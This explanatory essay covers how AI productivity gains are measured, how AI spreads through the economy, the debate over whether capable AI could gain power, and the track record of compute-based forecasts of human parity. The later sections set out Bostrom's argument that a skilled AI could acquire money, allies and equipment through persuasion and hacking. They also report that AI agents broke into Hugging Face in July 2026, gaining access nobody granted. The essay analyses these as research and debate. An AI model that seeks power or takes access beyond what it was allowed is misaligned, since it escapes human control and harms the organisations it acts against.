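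Surveys can reach people who avoid experiments. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR saw reasons to doubt numbers this high, and its own trial had shown that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time.

METR (2026) says the survey asked about value and speed separately. The two can differ when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have left undone. For example, a programmer might have fixed four bugs in an eight-hour day before using AI. AI doesn't help her fix bugs, but it lets her build a dashboard in one hour instead of 16. She now fixes two bugs and builds four dashboards a day.

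- On her old tasks, she is no faster than before.
- On her new mix of tasks, she does in 8 hours what would have taken 68 by hand, so she is 8.5 times as fast.
- If a dashboard is worth 60% as much to her employer as a bug fix, the value of her day's work has risen by 10%.

All three figures are correct, and she could give any of them if asked how much AI had sped her up. The same problem affects attempts to measure productivity from records of agents' work. In February, METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with Claude Code, a programming agent. METR presented the method as a way to find an upper limit on the productivity gain. The transcripts show what the agents produced, but not whether anybody would have paid for that work without them.

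### The same task with an older and a newer model

METR avoided the refusals by comparing two AI models, so that every participant worked with one. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

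Everyone in the pilot had the same task, so people could not pick work to suit their model. The pilot counted only active human time, which avoids the problem of timing several agents at once but leaves out the cost of running the agents and the time spent waiting for them. It also covered only one task, which had a clear numerical goal, the kind of work agents do best.

People with Fable 5 did not necessarily achieve 1.8 times as much in a full day, because the first improvements to a program are usually the easiest and the second half of the day may add little. The pilot also cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people down, Fable 5 could be 1.8 times as fast and still save them less time than that figure suggests. A series of such trials could still track progress from model to model, even after nobody is willing to work without AI.

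### Speed-ups inside AI companies

AI companies have more agents, and more practice with them, than almost any other employer. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast on its benchmark index as before October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8).

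Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make a company faster to the same degree. Some work has to wait for other work. If AI speeds up a share s of a process by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

When AI makes half of the process 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.85 times as fast. This is close to Anthropic's 1.9 only by coincidence, since nobody has published the real share, but the formula shows that the two figures need not conflict. Even an infinitely fast assistant could only double the speed of this process, because the other half would take as long as before.

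METR thought AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and staff told it that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom replaced them. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result went against METR's expectations, which makes wishful thinking less likely.

The estimate still has weaknesses. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also have to take much of the estimate on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

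By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but that the laboratory's internal measure of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, the laboratory credited extra computation and investment in its organisation.

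AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If typing code takes up a fifth of a research project and AI cuts that time to zero, the project goes only 1.25 times as fast. The 88% figure is also consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI works mainly as an assistant. The two companies may use AI differently, and each measures progress with its own index.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. AI could contribute a great deal without raising the overall pace, for instance if other sources of progress were contributing less. Or the newest models may have increased AI's effect on the pace since October. The October account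 deserves more weight on pace because it included measurements.

OpenAI's researchers plainly value their AI agents, which complete about half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive. OpenAI estimated that the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, and the researchers are enthusiastic users whose employer pays for the agents. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that testing an experimental tool now takes a day instead of several, but adds that more research activity does not prove faster scientific progress.

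### Why benchmarks can overstate usefulness, and understate it

METR's time horizons and its 2025 trial seemed to contradict each other that year. Models were completing ever longer programming tasks, while experienced programmers lost time by using them. In a talk described by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker compared what the two measure. The benchmark gives an agent credit for finishing a self-contained task that software can score. The trial measured the time until a programmer was satisfied with a change to a project that other people would have to maintain. Code can pass every automatic test and still be so badly organised that a maintainer sends it back.

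Benchmark designers have good reason to choose tasks that a program can grade, since human judges are slow and expensive, but this favours well-defined tasks. Naam calls this a form of selection bias in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and thinks it has misled forecasters. Hong and colleagues add that designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and that companies sometimes train models for the test. A rising score can therefore reflect real progress but still greatly exaggerate how much of a job the model could take over.

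Strict tests of finished work, by contrast, can understate how useful an agent is. If a designer needs four hours to make a graphic but only one to fix an agent's rejected draft, the test records a failure even though the draft saves her three hours.

An agent with a low success rate can also save time if its work is quick to check. The average project in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 28.9 hours. If a customer could brief an agent and inspect the result in one hour, trying the agent first would save human time on average if it succeeded more than 3.5% of the time. Fable 5's success rate was more than four times that. Whether this would also save money depends on the agent's fees and on how reliably the customer can spot a faked render.

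People who use AI every day learn which jobs to give it, whereas a benchmark gives every task to every model. They also try things that no benchmark includes. Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issues, then set prices and wrote a marketing plan.

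Mollick rated the model as almost equal to human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, but he pointed out that computer work is only one part of most jobs. A reviewer can judge the newsletter's first issue in an afternoon, but someone has to sell subscriptions for a year to find out whether the business works.

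## Why capability does not by itself bring economic effect or power over events

A model that can do a job well has no economic effect until people use it, and the effect usually stays small until they change how they work. Power over events also requires money, equipment, other people's cooperation, and permission or a way to act without it. Researchers disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI could acquire these for itself.

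### From a method to a reorganised workplace

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however quickly the models improve. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and the spread of those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the spread into early adoption and adaptation.

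| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much it helps people | Unreliable results, and the final details of a finished product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety concerns |
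| Adaptation | Products tailored closely to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Even when millions of people have access to a method, they may not use it until the product improves. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically.

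Habits take longer to change. One survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by only 0.125 to 0.875%.

Factory electrification shows why adaptation can take the longest. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that drove the machines through belts, so owners had to place machines where the belts could reach. Many owners first replaced only the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the order of the work. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, and they could learn what worked only by trying it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul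 David, who found that electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

An office can make the same mistake as those factory owners. Suppose an insurer takes ten eight-hour days to settle a claim. Writing takes two hours, and the rest is mostly waiting for documents and signatures. An AI that writes instantly cuts the total by 2.5%. The insurer could save far more time by letting software approve small claims on its own, but managers would have to decide which errors they could accept, and a regulator might have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up work that earlier software had already made fast, while the main delays come from regulation and other outside constraints.

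Where errors are dangerous, slow adoption can be sensible. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

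### The capability overhang

The gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people get from them is known as the capability overhang. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) urged the world to track it and predicted that AI could bring economic growth of 10% a year or more. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published the same month, tried to measure the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working out an answer.

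OpenAI compared subscribers on the same $20-a-month plan. A heavy user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Heavy users sent more messages and asked harder questions, which took almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

In a comparison of more than 70 countries, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. A $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in Pakistan than in the United States, so probably only keen users pay for it there. The averages therefore don't show that the typical Pakistani uses AI more deeply than the typical American. OpenAI acknowledges this bias.

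These figures compare users with one another, not with what the models can do, so they do not show that the typical user should use the models more. Reasoning tokens measure how much work a model does, not how valuable the result is. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with better memory settings while writing far fewer tokens.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the conclusion because it sells the products it wants people to use more. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that greater use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and that the company's report does not address this. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, making the same case for deeper use.

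The overhang may still be real. The more direct evidence is that, among people who used ChatGPT every month through an employer's paid plan, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning. Some of them may have needed neither, but it seems unlikely that this was true of them all.

The gap in AI use between companies has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the tenth of its business customers that use AI most with those in the middle. The top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many by June. Both groups could use the same models, so access to better ones can't explain the difference. Much of it probably came from agents, which generate far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. OpenAI cautions that a short response can be worth more than a long one. The figures therefore show that some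 firms delegate much more work to AI, but they don't measure how much those firms gain from it.

### Use, profits and output in 2026

AI can raise output before anyone does useful work with it, because building data centres is itself economic activity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that this construction had raised US output by about 0.3%. The effect is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history because companies import most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%.

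Furman's estimate leaves out gains from using AI. He thought these had begun but called the signs "debatable and not large". Judging by the model, if construction stopped and AI shares fell back to their earlier prices, the boost from both would roughly reverse. Productivity gains would be more likely to last, because people would still know how to do the work faster.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026. They judge AI's effects on jobs and productivity to be small so far, and think the recent rise in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI.

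冯 (2026), in the July Chinese business report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, reports that Furman sorts firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they pay people to explore AI but do not yet produce more. Most have not used it at scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and made large gains. Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total, or roughly 0.14 points a year since ChatGPT appeared. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

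Heavy investment has also strained the finances of companies that sell AI. That July, Alphabet and Tesla reported strong revenue growth but negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on running costs and investment than they took in. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow while it builds, so this does not show that the investment has failed, but it does mean that investors are waiting for customers to find enough use for AI to pay for it.

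Slow gains at first would not be surprising. Economists describe a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms reorganise and then rises above its old level. Suppose 100 people make 100 units a day. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, output falls to 90 units a day. Measured productivity drops by 10% because the statistics do not count the new design as output. If the redesign then lets the 100 people make 120 units a day, measured productivity rises by a third from that low.

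Some economists and AI specialists think the rise in productivity has started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase". But output per hour can also rise when firms add equipment or work their existing staff and machines harder. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes these effects grew by 0.07% in the year to March 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

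Better methods of work should raise the adjusted measure, so it seems premature to say that the gains have arrived. So far, the figure is consistent both with a dip before later gains and with no gains to come.

### A tutor that students seldom used

A school trial in Tennessee provides more direct evidence that a capable product can go unused. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students at 18 middle schools for two years. The students were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen grades, they practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds the answer.

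The trial removed most of the usual obstacles to adoption. The software was free to students, school time was set aside for it, a teacher was present, and help was one click away. Almost all students (96%) tried the tutor at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

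Students in the programme did improve, but their scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, compared with about 0.3 for good human tutoring. A gain of 0.07 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The students got the AI tutor and extra practice together, so the trial can't show how much the tutor added. Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains, so the practice could account for all of the improvement.

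Nor does it show that AI tutors fail when students use them. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that most students did not use it that way. More use would not necessarily mean more learning, so judging adoption by token counts could overstate its success. In an earlier experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam without it.

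### Whether the boldest users set the pace

Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that average adoption may matter less than what the boldest users do. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT on a phone without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

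Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix serious uses with mundane ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who does that still makes the decision. The two surveys asked different questions, and both are now old.

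The AI Futures Project makes a stronger point when it argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the users who matter most. An AI company already knows how to use a new model in its own research, and can do so the day training finishes. Progress there can be fast even if adoption is slow almost everywhere else. National productivity depends largely on the typical firm, which has barely changed how it works, while the pace of AI research depends on a few companies that use agents constantly. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic therefore does not conflict with the weak national figures. Narayanan and Kapoor's findings on adoption are good evidence about the economy, but much weaker evidence about how capable AI will become.

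### The argument that intelligence is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that very capable AI need not gain control over people. Their essay reasons roughly as follows:

1. What matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Intelligence is hard to define, especially across species, and no single scale measures it.
2. People owe their power mainly to knowledge, tools and large organisations such as governments. Their biology has hardly changed since prehistory, but they can now alter the planet's climate.
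3. AI is another tool that people can use, so the right comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them.
4. AI could far outdo such people at only a few real tasks. Computers win at chess because chess rewards fast calculation. In forecasting an election, chance limits everyone, and trained people are already close to the limit.
5. Greater capability therefore need not bring greater power. Organisations can restrict what an AI system has access to, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it.

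The second premise is historically accurate. A brilliant engineer stranded on an island without tools could not make a telephone, and even a thousand such engineers could not make one for many years. But humans invented the tools, and other animals in the same surroundings did not. So intelligence may have little power without tools but still be what eventually produces them.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, since any improvement in AI also makes the people who use it more capable. It is informative only if the person still contributes something. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player paired with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. If the same became true of other work, people would keep authority over AI without adding any skill. That authority can still be real control, as when shareholders and voters direct experts who know far more than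 they do. But this works because the experts mostly accept their direction and the law can restrain those who don't.

Alexander and his colleagues mainly dispute the fourth premise. They agree that some forecasting error is unavoidable but see no reason to think that people are near the minimum. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters available. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, and then found that teams of them using simple software did better still. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the current best for the limit.

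Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misreads them. They never meant a fixed biological limit, and they expect better data, training and tools, including AI, to improve human forecasts. They claim that forecasting needs little computation, so a well-equipped team can get nearly everything out of the available data. This claim is at least testable. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by 2026 language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting but still trailed superforecasters. That neither confirms nor refutes the prediction, which concerned trained people.

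### The argument that skill can acquire power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known opposing argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He accepted that a new AI system might start with no money, machines or allies, but argued that it could obtain them if it were skilled enough. A system that was very good at business could earn money and buy what it needed. One very good at persuasion could recruit people, and one very good at hacking could take control of equipment it did not own. A system good enough at improving AI could also give itself the skills it lacked.

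People acquire power in similar ways. A founder who cannot build a rocket can raise money and hire engineers who can. The argument requires only that the AI be good at getting others to do things. Clever people with little influence do not refute it, because it does not equate intelligence with power. A single clever person is limited by having one body, a finite working day and many equally clever rivals.

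Copies and speed are important to Bostrom's case. A company that trains one good model can run as many copies as its hardware allows, whereas training another human expert takes decades. If the Colossus 2 data centre ran at a tenth of its maximum speed, it could produce about 550 million tokens a second from a model with 10¹¹ parameters. That would be enough for 11 million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, about 15 times as fast as a person speaks.

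Eleven million copies of one model, unlike 11 million different experts, share the same gaps in knowledge and may all make the same mistake. They are most useful for work that divides into independent parts with checkable results, such as trying many approaches to a proof. They would help less with a plan in which each step depends on the one before. Still, no human organisation can hire millions of identically trained workers in an afternoon.

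Neither side has shown how much power a given amount of skill would bring. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power requires more than skill. But obtaining money, tools and help usually depends partly on skill, so their premises don't rule out an AI system that acquires these resources. How much power it could gain depends on the obstacles that would remain even if it thought quickly and made no mistakes.

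### Experiments

Some facts can't be worked out from what people already know. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain parasite, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average, or more than 40 years. A clever chemist could number the compounds in binary, with ten digits each, and make ten mixtures. The first mixture would contain every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the compounds do not interfere with one another, each result would give one digit of the working compound's number.

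The chemist could test all ten mixtures at once, so intelligence cuts the search from 40 years to one month and uses very little material. But even a perfect thinker would need ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations, too few to single out one compound in 1,000. Greater intelligence also wouldn't make the parasite die sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that experiments can be slow and costly. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developing driverless cars took more than two decades because each new round of practice on real roads had to be safe. They also expect societies to refuse rapid experiments on people, whether with drugs or economic policy. Alexander and his colleagues respond that AI needs much more driving practice than a teenager only because it learns poorly from data, and they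 expect its learning to improve.

The parasite example suggests that both are partly right. Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, and can sometimes use old data in place of new experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without a new laboratory measurement of each protein, but it learned from structures that biologists had measured over decades. The remaining experiments still take as long as the process they observe. To learn whether a drug prevents strokes over five years, researchers have to wait five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

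### Unpredictable systems

In some systems, small errors grow until they make a forecast useless. If an error doubles every two days, it becomes about 1,000 times as large in 20 days. A forecaster who measured the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would gain only 20 more days of useful forecasts. The gain is smaller for real weather, because errors in its smallest movements grow faster. Extra intelligence can improve the instruments and the model, but each extra day of useful forecasts requires another large gain in precision.

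Elections and wars also depend on accidents and on choices that people have not yet made. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that even superhuman foresight has limits, but it doesn't support their view that trained people are already close to those limits.

Control, however, does not always require prediction. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level by making corrections many times a second, even though it can't forecast each gust. An AI system that reacted quickly to events could likewise gain an advantage in a market or a conflict without foreseeing much. Bostrom's case depends less on perfect foresight than on the AI being faster and more skilled than its competitors.

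### Materials and permission

A plan for a factory produces nothing until someone builds it and installs the machines. Bostrom thought that a very fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects because the physical world would seem slow to it. The AI Futures Project concedes that adoption faces more barriers in industry, where it may require robots and refitted factories, but expects AI to help overcome them. Software can find a cheaper supplier or a design that needs less steel, but it can't produce the steel itself, and an AI system that depends on new chips has to wait for the few companies able to manufacture them.

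Permission differs from the other limits because people impose it and can change it. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, a driverless-car company, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a large part of why it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. They argue that firms also have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since costly errors are bad for business. Under the rule of "least privilege" in computer security, each program gets only the access its task requires. An AI system that answers customers' questions, for example, does not need permission to move the company's money.

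But people may give AI access because it is convenient. Alexander and his colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and mention that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. Answering an official's questions is very different from commanding an army, but an adviser whom busy people routinely follow can have a good deal of influence without formal authority.

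Access controls can also fail. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, as *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) describes. The incident is evidence that skilled AI agents can gain access nobody granted them, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that the company revoked the affected credentials and strengthened its defences.

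Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improving AI would still face these limits, because a better technical design does not remove a bottleneck outside the machine. But they admit that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if such AI arrives. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to work on the bottlenecks themselves, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. That might reduce a two-year wait for a permit to a day, but it would not shorten the month a drug takes to work.

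## How forecasts of human parity have been framed, and how they have fared

Most forecasts of when machines will match people predict something narrower and measurable, such as the price of computing power or the length of task an AI model can complete. Each measure covers only one step between computing power and effects in the world, and the forecaster has to assume that the other steps will follow. A forecast can therefore predict its measure correctly and still be wrong about when machines will do people's work.

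### Moravec's million-fold gap

Hans Moravec began basing forecasts on hardware as a student at Stanford in the 1970s. His laboratory's PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a million-pixel image. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the human visual system applies about 1,000 such operations to each of ten images a second, which made the computer 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate, based on how often 40 billion neurons could switch on or off, also gave a factor of roughly a million.

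Moravec thought engineers could close this gap in ten years. In 1976, $1,000 bought a machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper in five years and ten times cheaper again in the next five. Enough computing power to match a person would cost $1 million in 1986.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he first estimated the brain's computing power in 1974, at 10¹² operations per second, and that AI researchers in the mid-1980s were still using machines that performed about 10⁶. By the end of the 1970s he had already postponed his forecast of human parity to the late 1990s, and only if governments put as much effort into AI as into weapons laboratories. The new date was about right for the hardware. The fastest supercomputer performed 1.5×10¹² operations per second in 1997,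 but its owners did not use it for AI.

### Whether machines or ideas were missing

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, had helped write the Dartmouth proposal and still thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. He joked that the field lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power.

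Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and needed only faster machines. McCarthy called this false. Using Moravec's own figures, he argued that if speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should already have been able to demonstrate a solution to the vision problem, even if it was too slow to be useful. Applying 1,000 operations to one picture would take the PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

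Later software lets us judge this argument. A machine that performed a million operations per second could run the image-recognition program ResNet-152 on one picture in under three hours, if it had enough memory to store the weights. McCarthy was right that a slow computer could do such work with the right program. But training ResNet-152 on the same machine would have taken more than 300,000 years. Nobody could have produced the program by training it in 1976, so Moravec was closer to the truth about what was holding the field back.

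McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted. He was also right that speed alone would not guarantee AI, because supercomputers reached Moravec's original target long before anyone had software that could see as well as a person.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) used the history of AI to argue that limited computing power had held the field back. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second because budgets shrank as fast as prices. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. The timing fits Moravec's view, although researchers also gained better methods and more data in the 1990s.

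Moravec also used chess as evidence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a general-purpose computer performing 3×10¹² instructions per second. This was one thirtieth of Moravec's latest estimate for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess. But in 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster strength. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Better software had cut the computing power needed for top-level chess by a factor of about 10,000, so Deep Blue's speed is weak evidence of how much of his brain Kasparov was using.

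### Kurzweil and Bostrom

Moravec raised his estimate for the brain twice, to 10¹³ operations per second in the 1980s and to 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. He got both figures by scaling up from the retina, first by number of neurons and later by volume. He also began to predict when that much computing power would be cheap, arguing that a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars would be wasted on work any person could do.

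The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose a higher target and an earlier date. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020. In *THE SINGULARITY*, he estimated the brain's speed at 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second. By the time of *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he had halved that figure but kept the date.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) gave a range for the brain's computing power. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end and calculated an upper end of about 10¹⁷ from 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. He then asked when the fastest supercomputer would reach the upper end if speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months. Going from 1.5×10¹² to 10¹⁷ takes 16 doublings, or 16 to 24 years.

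| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10¹² | $1 million | 1986 | Missed by more than a decade |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Beaten, with about 10¹⁴ in 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | Before 2030 | Met by about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2020 | Missed, with about 10¹⁴ in 2023 |
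| Bostrom, 1998, lower end | 10¹⁴ | Any | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper end | 10¹⁷ | Any | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |

Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast. Moravec and Bostrom did better. Forecasting hardware 20 years ahead to within a few years is impressive, given how often engineers warned that chip progress was about to end.

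But the machines that met these targets did not perform like people. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower figure in 2005, and in October of that year he noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Language models that could converse fluently about almost anything reached the public only in 2022. The computation needed for training explains much of the delay. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Blue Gene/L would have needed 12 years at full speed to do that much.

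All three forecasters knew hardware was not enough. Moravec anticipated the split between training and use. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large data sets and copy the results into many robots. Kurzweil said that without the right software, a machine with the brain's computing power would be only a very fast calculator. He and Bostrom both expected the software to come from neuroscience. Bostrom guessed that scientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012, and Kurzweil expected effective models of most of the brain by about 2025. Neither prediction came true, and the software came mostly from training on text.

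Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, may therefore come true by a route he did not foresee. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* mentions that Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on the 2029 date with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Their rules call for interviews lasting hours, so five-minute chats do not settle the bet.

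Kurzweil's forecasts for the whole of humanity look less likely to prove right. He put the human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second and expected machines to overtake it around 2030. The world's AI chips performed about 3.5×10²² FLOP/s in late 2026. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 10²⁶ around 2035.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045 for the "singularity", a rupture in history caused by machine intelligence. He calculated that by then the computers built each year would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. AI Impacts found no reason why the rupture should come at a billion times human computing power rather than at parity. Kurzweil also argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but he never showed that it would produce the software needed for machine intelligence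 by 2045.

The record is strong evidence against the idea that machines gain human abilities soon after they match the brain's computing power. It is consistent with the weaker claim that people will not build a machine with human abilities until they have roughly as much computing power as a brain. A machine that could do everything a person can on far less than 10¹³ FLOP/s would refute this weaker claim.

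### Forecasting from training compute

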